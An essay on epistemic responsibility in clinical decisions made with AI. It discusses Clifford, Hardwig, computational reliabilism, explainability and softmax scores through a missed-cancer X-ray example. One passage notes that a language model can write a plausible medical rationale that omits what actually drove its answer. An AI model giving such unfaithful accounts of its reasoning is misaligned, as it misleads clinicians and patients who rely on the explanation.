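# Epistemic responsibility when clinicians decide with AI: who knows, who decides and who answers for the outcome

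## What is epistemic responsibility, and what do clinicians and AI share in a decision?

Epistemic responsibility is the duty to form, check and stand behind a belief with proper care. The term also covers the fault of failing to do so. The idea comes from the philosophy of knowledge, and it has practical consequences in medicine because a doctor's belief about what is wrong with a patient leads directly to treatment. Many doctors now form such beliefs with a clinical decision support system, which is software that gives clinicians a finding, risk score, diagnosis or recommendation about a patient. Hybrid decision making is the process in which the software's output and the clinician's judgement both shape one decision.

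### A wrong diagnosis

Suppose a man with a cough and a fever has a chest X-ray. An AI system analyses the image and displays "85% pneumonia, 10% cancer, 5% tuberculosis". The doctor reads this first, then looks at the image, sees nothing that rules out pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics. The man has cancer, and nobody finds it for several months. The doctor read the percentages as most people would, concluding that the man had pneumonia because it was the most likely diagnosis, but their meaning is less obvious than it looks.

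Nobody knew that the man had cancer, though several people had relevant information. The doctor knew his history. The developers knew, or could have found out, how often their system mistakes a tumour for an infection. The hospital knew what sort of patients it treats and could have asked whether the training images came from similar patients. As for who decided, the doctor signed the prescription, but the system had ranked the possible diagnoses before she weighed them, and hospital managers had chosen to show her that ranking. When the man wants to know why he got antibiotics for a tumour, he will ask the doctor, who cannot explain why the system ranked pneumonia first. Users, and often developers, cannot say how a system reached its output, a problem known as opacity.

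So the person who knows, the person who decides and the person who answers for the outcome can be different people. We need an argument to conclude that a doctor who made a decision knew enough to make it, or that a system that was wrong is to blame, though both are easy to assume.

### The duty to know

In his 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief*, Clifford describes a shipowner who doubts that an old emigrant ship is sound, talks himself out of his doubts and lets it sail. The ship sinks in mid-ocean. Clifford judges the owner guilty of the deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was sound, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, and lucky that nobody found out. By the same reasoning, a doctor who glances at an AI's diagnosis of pneumonia and looks no further is careless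 even when the patient does have pneumonia.

Clifford wrote that a man too busy to study a question "should have no time to believe." Most emergency departments could not operate if they took this literally. But the same essay allows that people often have a duty to act on probabilities before the evidence justifies belief, since acting and watching the result is one way to get better evidence. A doctor can therefore give the antibiotics, keep cancer open as a possibility and check later whether the shadow on the lung has cleared, but on Clifford's terms she may not stop investigating because of the 85%.

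*Epistemic Responsibility, Gettier Analysis and its Influence in Feminist Philosophy* (Anthony and Yadav, 2026) traces the modern discussion of epistemic responsibility to the replies to Edmund Gettier, who showed in 1963 that a belief can be true and justified and still fall short of knowledge. Hilary Kornblith, one of those who replied, described the epistemically responsible agent in 1983 as someone whose actions follow from a desire for true beliefs. He counted a belief as justified only if such an agent's conduct could have produced it. A justified belief therefore requires gathering evidence properly as well as reasoning well from it. Kornblith illustrates a failure to do the first with Jones, a young physicist so hungry for praise that he pays no attention to a colleague's devastating objection and leaves it out of his reasoning.

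Simion, in *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts*, agrees that Jones ought to have changed his mind and that ignoring evidence damages a belief's justification, but rejects Kornblith's further claim that justification implies responsibility. Their disagreement is mostly about how norms of belief fit into a scientific picture of the world, but it also helps separate whether the evidence supported the doctor's belief from whether she took proper care in reaching it. These two questions may not always have the same answer.

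Code (2020), in *Epistemic Responsibility*, first published in 1987, drew attention to what she called a "responsibility to know". A North American who rents a car in Britain, drives on the right and causes an accident cannot plead ignorance of the rule, because anyone who drives there has a duty to learn it. In another of Code's examples, the makers of a new contraceptive test it on many women but do not follow the women for long enough. She argues that nobody can responsibly pronounce such a drug safe. The duty here falls on whoever vouches for the product, before any doctor prescribes it. A developer who tests an X-ray system on many images but never finds out what happened to the patients is in much the same position.

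### Cause, answerability, blame and liability

"Responsible" has several meanings, and we need to separate them in the X-ray case. Causal responsibility is a contribution to the outcome, which the software, the scanner, the training images and the doctor all make. Answerability means owing others the reasons for a conclusion or act. Blame is a judgement that someone did wrong without an adequate excuse. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. In medicine it often depends on the standard of care, the level of skill and caution that the law expects of a reasonable clinician. Moral accountability and legal liability can each exist without the other, as *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) points out.

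Answerability is the least familiar of these. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) says it requires someone able and willing to give the reasons and someone else entitled to ask for them. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a public official who ranks job applicants with software. She explains truthfully that the ranking looked like the fairest and most accurate method she had time for. Because she was poorly trained, she does not know that the software is unsuited to the post. Her reasons are honest, but no reasonable person should accept them. The doctor may be in the same position. "The screen showed 85% for pneumonia" could accurately describe her thinking and still be a bad answer to the patient if nobody had tested the system on people like him.

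Buckley, a philosopher at Penn State Harrisburg, argues that people can be epistemically responsible for failings that reveal nothing bad about who they are. He is disputing some theories of epistemic blame, which hold that a lapse must show something objectionable about the person. One example is a conscientious doctor who makes a mistake at the end of a long shift. She might still own the mistake, meaning that the harmful failure is properly attributed to her because she had a professional duty to avoid it.

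### Control and knowledge

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that what people do under force or through ignorance seems involuntary, and that praise and blame belong to voluntary acts. Philosophers have since developed this into two conditions for responsibility. The control condition is that the person could influence the act or its outcome, and the epistemic condition is that she knew, or should have known, what mattered about the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things the person may need to be aware of: what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. Philosophers dispute the details, especially whether awareness of alternatives is necessary. The doctor knew that she was prescribing antibiotics and that a wrong diagnosis does harm, but she did not foresee an untreated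 cancer. Most philosophers deny that culpable ignorance is a full excuse, so her ignorance fully excuses her only if it was not her fault.

Habli and colleagues show how a machine can weaken both conditions even when the doctor makes the final decision. Their example is AI Clinician, a proof-of-concept system from Imperial College London for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It takes 48 features from the patient's electronic record and recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for each four-hour period. At the time of their paper, its developers had evaluated it only on past records. The doctor can refuse a recommendation but cannot control how the system weighs the data, and what she knows about the patient differs from what is in the record. The body loses some fluid in ways that no electronic record captures, so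 the system may recommend more fluid for a patient whom any doctor at the bedside can see is waterlogged. The doctor's knowledge is also limited because the system is opaque, and she cannot trace how it reached its recommendation.

Habli and colleagues see a dilemma for a doctor who uses an AI system. If she works out her own answer each time, the system adds little; if she accepts its advice blindly, she gives up the control and understanding that made her accountable. This seems to overlook partial checks. A doctor can look at a patient's swollen legs without recalculating the dose, and such checks may catch a good share of bad advice with modest effort, though how much they catch needs to be measured. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved, including developers and safety engineers, robustly meets the traditional conditions for being responsible for the system's decisions.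 If so, the result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems someone should be held responsible although nobody meets the conditions.

### What a claim of responsibility has to name

Guidelines for medical AI often state that clinicians remain responsible, which leaves open for what and to whom. According to Poudyal (2026), in *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, a genuine claim of responsibility names a bearer, a belief or decision, an action that others expect of the bearer, a standard, an audience with a claim to reasons, and a consequence if the bearer fails. Poudyal examined 366 titles and abstracts about generative AI in higher education. "Responsible AI" and its close variant appeared 83 times, and such phrases rarely identified who was accountable for what. Medical writing may do better, but the instruction to "verify the output" has the same gaps.

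In the X-ray case, one claim would be that the doctor owes the patient reasons for concluding that he had pneumonia, and that she should have compared the image with his history and any earlier films, as a competent colleague would. If she did not, she would have to tell him so, repair what she can and perhaps face her professional regulator. It can also be true that the hospital owes its patients and doctors reasons for buying the system, and should have tested it on local cases first.

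Patients are easy to overlook. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of US adults think it extremely or very important that a healthcare provider tells them when it uses AI in their care. Wanting to know is weaker than having a right to reasons, but patients cannot ask about an AI system if they don't know it was used.

### Where the human judgement falls

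How much the doctor contributes depends on what the AI does and when. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, group the ways clinicians and AI work together into three broad modes: assistance or second reading, triage or task allocation, and workflows in which the AI proposes and a human verifies. A finer division helps show where the judgement is made.

| Role of the AI | What happens | Where the human judgement falls |
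|---|---|---|
| Advice after the clinician's own reading | The clinician reaches a view, then sees the output | In the first view, then in the choice to keep or change it |
| Advice before the reading | The output is on the screen when the clinician opens the case | On image and output together, with no independent view to compare |
| Triage | The system sorts the queue and flags urgent cases | In setting the thresholds, then on each case when its turn comes |
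| Second reader | Clinician and system each read the whole case | In the clinician's reading, then in settling disagreements |
| Conversational assistant | The clinician puts a question in words and gets a written answer | In what to ask and include, then in checking the answer |
| Action without case-by-case review | The system issues a result or starts a step by itself | In choosing, testing and limiting the system, and in later audits |

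The doctor in the X-ray story saw the advice before making her own reading. Had she written down her view first, she would have had something to compare with the 85%, and there would be a record of what she thought unaided. Clifford argued that nobody who already holds a strong belief can investigate it as fairly as someone in real doubt. A related modern problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it. One result is over-reliance, which means following a system more than its accuracy in the case warrants. A clinician who acts on wrong automated advice makes a commission error, and one who misses something because the system did not flag it makes an omission error. Omission errors are a particular risk in triage, where the harm may occur before the doctor has even opened the file.

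When doctors use a conversational assistant, much of their judgement goes into the question. If a doctor mentions a patient's cough and fever but leaves out the weight loss, the answer may not fit that patient. When a system acts without review, the individual doctor may make no judgement about the case, and the human judgement comes from the people who set the system up. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, argue against full automation in medicine. In their view, only humans have the autonomy and sentience that moral agency requires, so responsibility has to rest on human control and diligence. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* (2024) observes that writers on ethics often cite a "human in the loop" as necessary for a decision aid to be legitimate. The phrase is broad enough to fit at least the first five rows of the table, which is a reason not to rely on it.

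Clinicians now commonly use AI. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which questioned 1,692 physicians in January and early February 2026, 81% reported using AI professionally. The share was 38% in 2023, according to the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. These figures are self-reported and include a lot of paperwork. O'Reilly's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (2026) reports that 39% use it for summaries of research and standards of care, 30% to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 17% for assistive diagnosis. The 17% probably understates AI's effect on diagnosis, because a doctor who asks for a summary of the evidence on a stubborn pneumonia is often working towards a diagnosis. OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinicians' questions from the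 medical literature, estimates that 40% of US doctors use it daily.

### Where the research places responsibility

Research has concentrated on diagnostic interpretation, the less common use. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 empirical studies of clinicians working with AI, published from January 2015 to October 2025. Of these, 88 dealt with diagnostic interpretation, and relatively few linked the collaboration to patient outcomes.

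Twenty-seven of the studies discussed accountability. Thirteen of those left responsibility with the clinician, and the review reports no similar agreement on any other position. Two saw a tension in this, because clinicians kept the responsibility in principle while influence over the decision spread to vendors, developers, implementers and the people who design workflows. For example, the person who sets the threshold at which a triage system flags an X-ray influences the doctor's decision but usually doesn't meet the patient or sign anything.

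Thirteen papers make a weak consensus, and the studies seldom tested questions of accountability, so the count reflects a working assumption more than a finding. Some papers kept responsibility with the clinician because present systems are not reliable or explainable enough, an argument that weakens as systems improve. Habli and colleagues offer a stronger argument, based on the implicit promise that clinicians and healthcare organisations make to patients to exercise good judgement and act with competence. That promise still holds when the systems improve, and it binds the hospital as well as the doctor. It would be easier to keep with a record of when and how AI influenced each decision, but only six of the 140 studies proposed measures of this kind.

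## Who knows the diagnosis when an opaque system supplied it?

Clinicians promise patients good judgement, which requires good grounds for what they believe. The system in the X-ray story was wrong, but suppose the next patient does have pneumonia and the same system displays "pneumonia". The doctor accepts the output, though she cannot explain how the system reached it, and prescribes the right antibiotic. It is not obvious that she knew he had pneumonia.

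*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) uses the standard analysis of knowledge, on which a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she has good reasons to believe it. When a doctor believes a correct diagnosis from an opaque system, the dispute is about whether she has good reasons to believe it. Philosophers have compared relying on AI to reading an instrument or taking an expert's word. Hardwig's work suggests a further comparison, to a research team that collectively knows something no single member knows.

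### Reading an instrument

Doctors operate MRI scanners without fully understanding them, as Durán and Jongsma point out in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), and we still hold them responsible for using the scanners properly. If the X-ray system is an instrument too, the doctor is justified in the same way. She has reasons to think the device works and that she is using it as intended, while the people who built and calibrated it have the detailed evidence.

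In *Instrumental Perspectivism*, Mitchell (2019) asks whether scientists can treat machine learning like nuclear magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which uses magnetic fields to study molecules. She also considers the norms scientists use to judge such a detector reliable. In *AI in Science*, Žliobaitė (2026) describes AI systems as measuring instruments that learn. This description avoids attributing strong agency to them, but she warns that delegating inference as well as measurement brings risks and responsibilities.

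The comparison is weaker when it comes to inference, because a thermometer gives a temperature that the doctor must interpret, whereas the X-ray system gives a diagnosis and so has already done some of the interpreting. The system also has less theory behind it. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, traces our trust in microscopes to the laws of optics, the observer's prior knowledge and a scientific community that can accept or reject an observation. Optics predicts when a microscope will blur, but no comparable theory predicts which X-rays an image classifier will get wrong, so the doctor depends much more on tests of its performance.

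### Taking an expert's word

Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat is a premature ventricular contraction. He has no evidence for either belief, but he has good reason to think that somebody else has good reason to hold it. He calls this epistemic dependence. The dependent person may be unable to do the research, judge its merits or even understand it. Hardwig still counts the belief as rational, because otherwise people's beliefs would become less rational as their culture learned more. He adds that someone who insisted on thinking for himself about everything would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

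This describes a patient's reliance on a doctor well, but a doctor's reliance on software less well. Hardwig holds that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. If a radiologist tells the doctor that the man has pneumonia, the chain ends with the radiologist, who saw the patch on the lung and can point to it. When the diagnosis comes from software, the developers cannot take the radiologist's place, because they have never seen this X-ray and their evidence is about how often the system is right.

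The transmission view of testimony, which *Epistemic Authority, Testimony and the Transmission of Knowledge* (2012) discusses, raises a similar difficulty. On this view, a listener can normally gain knowledge by believing a speaker only if the speaker has that knowledge. If the software knows nothing, it has no knowledge to pass on, and the doctor's justification must come from somewhere else.

### Can software be an epistemic authority?

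An epistemic authority is someone whose better position to know gives others a reason to believe what she tells them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that some AI systems may qualify, because authority depends on reliability and a superior position to know, and does not necessarily require beliefs or an intention to communicate. The paper also counts opacity as a similarity to human experts, whose reasoning laypeople often cannot follow. Some accounts of authority do require beliefs, but the paper argues against them on the grounds that AI systems intuitively serve as authorities already. This argument seems weak to me as it stands, since people can treat something as an authority when they shouldn't.

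The paper also formulates AI preemptionism, the view that users should treat the output of a recognised AI authority as a pre-emptive reason, one that replaces their own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Strictly applied, the view would require the doctor to set aside what she saw on the film. That would be especially risky if she knew something relevant that the system never received, such as the patient's weight loss.

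*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) rejects the idea that high accuracy can make an AI system a genuine expert, along with the supposed obligation to rely on its predictions. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison with experts against Boisseau's criticism. They say the comparison is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, which does not require AI to be an expert. They also suggest that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) calls AI systems that function like experts "pseudoexperts" and observes that we have to choose which of them to rely on, as we do with human experts. To choose, a doctor needs to know how well each system performs on patients like hers, which she can find out without settling whether software has beliefs.

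The doctor is an authority for the patient, too. Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues (2025), in *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine*, attribute her authority to her ability to examine, evaluate and select medical knowledge for a particular person's illness. An opaque output weakens this ability because she can only partly interpret it and may not notice when it is faulty. So even if the system makes her more accurate, she may be less able to tell the patient why she believes the diagnosis.

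### Knowing as a group

Hardwig's main example of shared knowledge is a particle physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors. Physicists and technicians spent about 50 person-years on the equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. They then split into five groups to analyse more than two million pictures and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig offers two ways to describe this and leaves the choice to the reader. Either individual authors know the result "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the team knows it and each member should say "we know".

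In the X-ray case, the radiographer knows that the image is sound, the developers know the system's error rate, the hospital's technical staff may know whether local patients resemble those the system was tested on, and the doctor knows the patient's history. Together they could have enough evidence for the diagnosis even if none of them does alone. But they also have to be connected in the right way, which in Hardwig's account means that each person relies on things she knows someone else knows. If the hospital tested the system on local patients but never told the doctor, she is still guessing even though the evidence exists.

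The group also has no specialist who can defend the step from this image to "pneumonia" the way specialists could defend their own parts of the physics experiment. It can only show that the system usually gets that step right. A member of such a group may still answer for the result. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that researchers who outsource epistemic work to AI enhancements remain as responsible as before for mistakes in the final product, though they may sometimes share that responsibility with the designers.

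### Reliability without an explanation

The doctor's justification depends heavily on the system's reliability, whichever comparison we choose. Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that mostly leads to true beliefs. Durán and Formanek, in *Grounds for trust* (2019), adapted the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma apply it to medicine, using the imaginary example of "dose-AI", an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses. On their account, if dose-AI is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that its doses are right, and nobody has to explain how it calculated them.

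The formal version compares two probabilities. If T means that the next set of results is trustworthy, then:

P(T | a reliable system produced the earlier results) > P(T | an unreliable process produced them by luck)

This separates a reliable system from one that has only been lucky so far. But the inequality holds even if the first probability is 60% and the second 50%, and nobody should calculate chemotherapy doses with a system that is right 60% of the time. Durán and Jongsma also require trustworthy results "most of the time", which does not specify how reliable a system must be before a hospital uses it.

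They take four sources of reliability from the earlier work on simulations. The last column applies them to the X-ray system.

| Source of reliability | What it involves | Example for the X-ray system |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Comparing the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data | Checking its diagnoses against ones that later tests confirmed |
| Robustness analysis | Finding out whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of it | Seeing whether the diagnosis changes with the scanner or exposure |
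| History of successful and unsuccessful implementations | Keeping methods that have worked and avoiding ones that have failed | Studying why earlier systems failed in hospitals |
| Expert knowledge | Having specialists judge and approve the system | Asking radiologists to review its errors |

Durán and Jongsma are less clear about transparency, the attempt to make a system's inner workings interpretable. They say that computational reliabilism does not require it, but later describe it as necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. Their main argument supports the first claim. To make an opaque system interpretable, developers typically add a second algorithm that produces a heat map or a decision tree. The user then needs a reason to believe the second algorithm's output, and that algorithm is opaque as well. This is a fair objection to treating explanations as self-evidently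 true, but it does not show that they are useless, because developers could test the second algorithm for reliability as they do the first.

Durán's more recent version groups the sources of reliability into three types: technical performance, the use of established scientific knowledge in building and running the system, and scrutiny by scientific and other communities through debate, testing and replication. He thinks that technical performance alone justifies very little. His example is a neural network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". The network had a 0.954 probability of ranking a randomly chosen "criminal" photo above a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one, which Durán loosely reads as classifying about 95% of photos correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which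 suggests that it had originally found a real pattern in the photos. Durán still denies that its output could justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal, because the network ignores everything else we know about crime.

He also gives a medical example from Caruana and colleagues, who found that a model for predicting pneumonia risk rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate for the hospital records, but those records reflected differences in the care patients had received. A doctor who assumed that the model predicted everyone's risk under the same care would draw a dangerous conclusion.

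These additions make computational reliabilism more plausible and more demanding. The doctor still doesn't have to explain the output, but a busy doctor could not check most of the sources herself, so she depends epistemically on developers, regulators and her hospital to have checked them.

Defenders of this approach, which Holm (2023) calls the Validation View, often compare AI with drugs. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm reports their argument that doctors routinely prescribe drugs whose mechanism remains unknown after decades of research. Doctors accept these drugs because randomised trials have shown that they work, so an AI system that passes tests of the same standard should be acceptable too.

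The comparison with drugs shows that medicine does not generally require an explanation before permitting a treatment, but it also sets a higher standard than many AI systems have met. A drug trial usually measures what happens to patients, whereas an accuracy test measures how often the software gives the right label. Holm quotes one statement of the Validation View under which systems should be tested on many distinct populations, with evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups are not disproportionately affected. Relatively few of the studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed measured patient outcomes.

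### The case for requiring an explanation

Holm defends the opposing Explanation View. It holds that a clinician is justified in using an opaque output only if someone offers her a post hoc (after-the-fact) explanation that lets her understand why the system gave it. Durán describes a tool called LIME that produces such explanations by building a simpler model of how the system behaves on cases similar to the one being explained. If a system predicts flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

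Critics raise two objections to post hoc explanations. The first is the "interpretability gap". A heat map of a lung image shows which areas mattered to the output but not what about them mattered. The doctor has to fill this in, and she will probably assume that the system responded to the features she would have noticed. The second objection is that a post hoc explanation is only a rationale. It need not describe what produced the output or have any causal connection to it, so it can give users a false impression of understanding. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and says that such explanations "must be wrong", because they misrepresent how the system reached its output.

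Holm answers the first objection by proposing added text that says which features of the highlighted area were significant. He answers the second by arguing that simplified models can explain things without being completely faithful to them. The ideal gas law, for example, simplifies how gases behave and still helps people understand them. The comparison is helpful, but physicists have tested the gas law extensively and know when it fails, such as at high pressure. Holm accepts that explanation tools would have to meet the standards of validated scientific models. So the Explanation View also needs validation, both of the explanations and of the system.

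Holm's positive argument comes from shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient deliberate using shared information. In an example he borrows from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks treatment options for a patient with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts and lists the likely side effects. She will want to know why this is better than the alternatives, and Holm thinks "the system is very accurate" is not a good enough answer. He limits the claim to decisions that doctor and patient should share. In other cases a validated record may be enough.

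Durán and Jongsma believe doctors need to explain what the proposed treatments would mean for the patient, but not the algorithm. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, also argues that shared decision-making is possible without explanations of opaque systems, and warns that insisting on simpler, interpretable models may reduce accuracy. Who is right about the breast cancer patient seems to depend on the other evidence. If trials show how much the operation reduces the risk for women like her, the doctor can discuss those results and treat the system's ranking as a prompt. If the ranking is the only reason to prefer the operation, the doctor has nothing to discuss except the system's record, and Holm's objection is strong.

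Holm also argues that an output alone is never enough to determine what to do, because choosing a treatment requires premises about what is good for the patient as well as about the facts. He imagines a patient, Hannah, who may think a treatment very bad because it would end an activity she cares about. However accurate the output, the doctor could not learn from it how much that matters to her. This argument is convincing, but it does not support the Explanation View, since an explanation of the output would not contain Hannah's values either.

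Durán and Jongsma accept the same distinction between a justified belief and a justified action. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, and another waits for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the output and are trying to be safe. In their commentary *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between belief and action. They find some of the arguments compelling but still see reasons to fear opaque systems.

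### A patient unlike the others

The two views are easiest to compare when the system's record may not apply to the patient. Suppose the X-ray system was right about 9,500 of the 10,000 patients in its validation set, or 95%, and the next patient's lungs are badly scarred from tuberculosis. Perhaps 200 patients in the set had similar scars, and the system was right about only 120 of them, or 60%. Its overall accuracy would still be 95% if it was right about 9,380 of the other 9,800. If nobody in the set had such scars, the doctor can infer very little about this patient from the 95%.

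A reliabilist has to say which process produced the doctor's belief. "Reading chest X-rays" is a reliable process here, but "reading chest X-rays of badly scarred lungs" may not be. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it has no agreed solution. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes computational reliabilism as frequentist, which suggests that reliability depends on the system's track record. Durán himself prefers to define reliability as a propensity to give true outputs across "an appropriate range of cases", including ones that have not occurred yet. His version gives the better answer, because a record of 95% on other people's lungs does not justify a belief about this patient without some reason to think that the scars make no difference.

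If the system happens to be right about the patient, the doctor's belief is true and perhaps understandable, but she does not know the diagnosis because she was lucky, much like the people in Gettier's cases. Mishra makes the related point that a doctor using a system to diagnose children's diseases has to ask how accurate its recommendation is in the specific case, and that the system's overall accuracy only partly answers this question.

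Something similar happened with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* (de Boer and Kudina, 2022) reports that IBM trained it on data from a single New York hospital with generally affluent patients. Oncologists in Taiwan noticed that its recommendations followed American prescribing habits, although Taiwanese patients often receive lower doses to minimise side effects. Durán adds that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best judgement. Disagreement with local doctors does not prove that the software was wrong, but it shows that a good reputation in one country was not enough reason to trust it in another.

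An explanation of the system's output might help if it exposed a bad reason. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina imagines a system that distinguishes wolves from wolf-like dogs with a high success rate, but relies on snow to do so because all the wolves in its training pictures stood in it. A person deciding whether to adopt an animal sees only the system's confident output. Babushkina argues that this person is obliged to ask what the system's apparent authority rests on. A heat map that highlighted the snow would answer that question and give the person a reason not to trust the output.

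The man with scarred lungs is a harder case. If the heat map highlights the scarred area, the doctor cannot tell whether the system has detected an infection there or mistaken the scar for one. An explanation can reveal some errors, but a reassuring one does not show that the output is correct. The doctor would do better to find out how the system performs on scarred lungs, or to compare the new film with an old one.

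### When the system writes its own explanation

In 2026, a doctor can ask a language model why it suggested pneumonia, object to the answer and get a reply. This weakens a contrast drawn by Ammeling and colleagues, who point out that two doctors who disagree can exchange arguments and say that a machine-learning decision system cannot. The contrast still holds for a classifier that displays a percentage. The language model's answers also seem to provide the text that Holm wanted to add to heat maps.

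But the second objection to post hoc explanations still applies. A language model can write a plausible medical argument for an answer it reached in some other way, and the argument may leave out what influenced the answer. If so, the explanation is poor evidence about how the system works. It would not reveal, for example, that the model had relied on something irrelevant in the patient's notes.

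The explanation may still be useful as an argument, which the doctor can check without knowing where it came from. If the model writes that the patch on the lung is new since last year's film and that the patient's white cell count is high, she can check both. If the claims are true and support pneumonia, she has evidence of her own and could defend the diagnosis to a colleague or the patient. Whether the argument describes how the system reached its answer matters little for this purpose. Hardwig's layman usually cannot use an expert's reasons this way because he cannot judge them, but a doctor often can.

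To check the system's argument for a diagnosis, a clinician has to go back to the patient and the records. She also has to ask what is missing, because an argument can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the weight loss that points to cancer. Finding the explanation convincing is much weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right, since a fluent system may argue well for wrong answers too. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* notes that post hoc explanations do not by themselves establish biological mechanisms or causes, and that they can raise, lower or fail to change clinicians' trust. These effects on trust do not show whether the diagnosis is right.

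Some arguments will also be beyond the doctor's competence to assess, for instance when a general practitioner asks about a rare genetic disease. She can confirm the facts about the patient but not the reasoning that connects them to the diagnosis. For the reasoning, she has to rely on a specialist or on the system's record with similar cases, if that record has been measured.

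## What may a clinician conclude from an AI output?

A doctor who knows how a system has performed on similar patients still has to decide what its output means for the patient in front of her. Babushkina and Votsis (2022) analyse this problem, using the output from the X-ray story as their example. They set out the reasoning that takes a doctor from the output to a treatment:

1. The output is "85% pneumonia, 10% cancer, 5% tuberculosis".
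2. Therefore the patient most likely has pneumonia.
3. Therefore he has pneumonia.
4. Therefore he should get treatment for pneumonia.

The software supplies only line 1, and the doctor infers the rest. Babushkina and Votsis think the reasoning goes wrong at line 2, because the output does not mean that pneumonia is the most likely diagnosis. Most people would question the later move from line 2 to line 3, which treats a likelihood as a fact.

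### How an image classifier arrives at 85%

Their argument depends on how a deep neural network learns to classify images. They call the X-ray image a data-carrier. It represents the patient's lungs at one moment and leaves out the rest of the patient, but it includes things unrelated to the disease, such as the background, and the network processes every pixel. A label is a word, such as "pneumonia", that the developers attach to a set of images. A radiologist understands the word to mean an infection of the lungs, but the network uses it only to separate one set of images from another. The pattern is a set of weights on features of the images. During training, an algorithm adjusts these weights until the images labelled "pneumonia" score as close as possible to 1 for that label.

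Babushkina and Votsis say that the network creates this pattern instead of discovering it, because training always produces some pattern, even if the images have nothing medically relevant in common. This argument leaves out testing. Developers normally test the network on new labelled images, where a pattern that fitted only the training images would do badly. Good results still don't prove that the pattern tracks the disease, since an irrelevant feature like the snow behind the wolves can appear throughout both sets of images.

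They also point out that the network has to describe every new image with the labels it already has. Many classifiers do this with a function called softmax, which turns a raw score z for each label into a percentage:

share for label i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all labels)

Raw scores of 2.83 for pneumonia, 0.69 for cancer and 0 for tuberculosis convert to shares of 85%, 10% and 5%. The shares add up to 100% for any image, so even if the man had a blood clot in his lung, for which this system has no label, the output would still divide 100% among pneumonia, cancer and tuberculosis.

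### Possibility instead of probability

According to Babushkina and Votsis, a network that outputs "most likely pneumonia" has only compared an image with other images, so its output does not mean that the case closely fits the concept of pneumonia. They call the result "trivial similarity" because any two things have something in common, and any shared feature, including noise, may count towards it.

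An output of 85% for pneumonia could also mean that 85 out of 100 cases like this one were pneumonia. One objection is that the training images are neither a representative sample of a population nor a record of cases over time, so the network had no information about how often pneumonia occurs. The diseases can also occur together. A tumour can block an airway and cause pneumonia behind it, and a patient who has both doesn't fit percentages that must add up to 100.

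They suggest treating the output as degrees of possibility, a concept from Lotfi Zadeh, who developed fuzzy set theory. Membership of a fuzzy set, such as "hot" or "cold", comes in degrees, whereas an animal is either a dog or not. On this view, 85% is the degree to which the image belongs to the set labelled "pneumonia". Zadeh illustrates the difference from probability with Hans, who could easily eat three eggs for breakfast (possibility 1) but seldom does (probability 0.1). A doctor who accepts this reading would treat pneumonia as a serious candidate and look for other evidence of how probable it is.

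This is sensible as a warning, but the numbers don't follow the rules for possibilities. If the man can't have both cancer and tuberculosis, the probability that he has one or the other is 10% + 5% = 15%, whereas the possibility is the larger of the two figures, 10%. If a list of diagnoses is complete, at least one of them must have possibility 1, and several can. Softmax outputs follow the rules of probability, though that doesn't make them accurate.

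### Testing the number on patients

A more basic reply is that whether a score behaves like a probability depends on how often patients who receive it turn out to have the disease, which a hospital can find out by following them up. Babushkina and Votsis instead work out what 85% means from how the network produced it.

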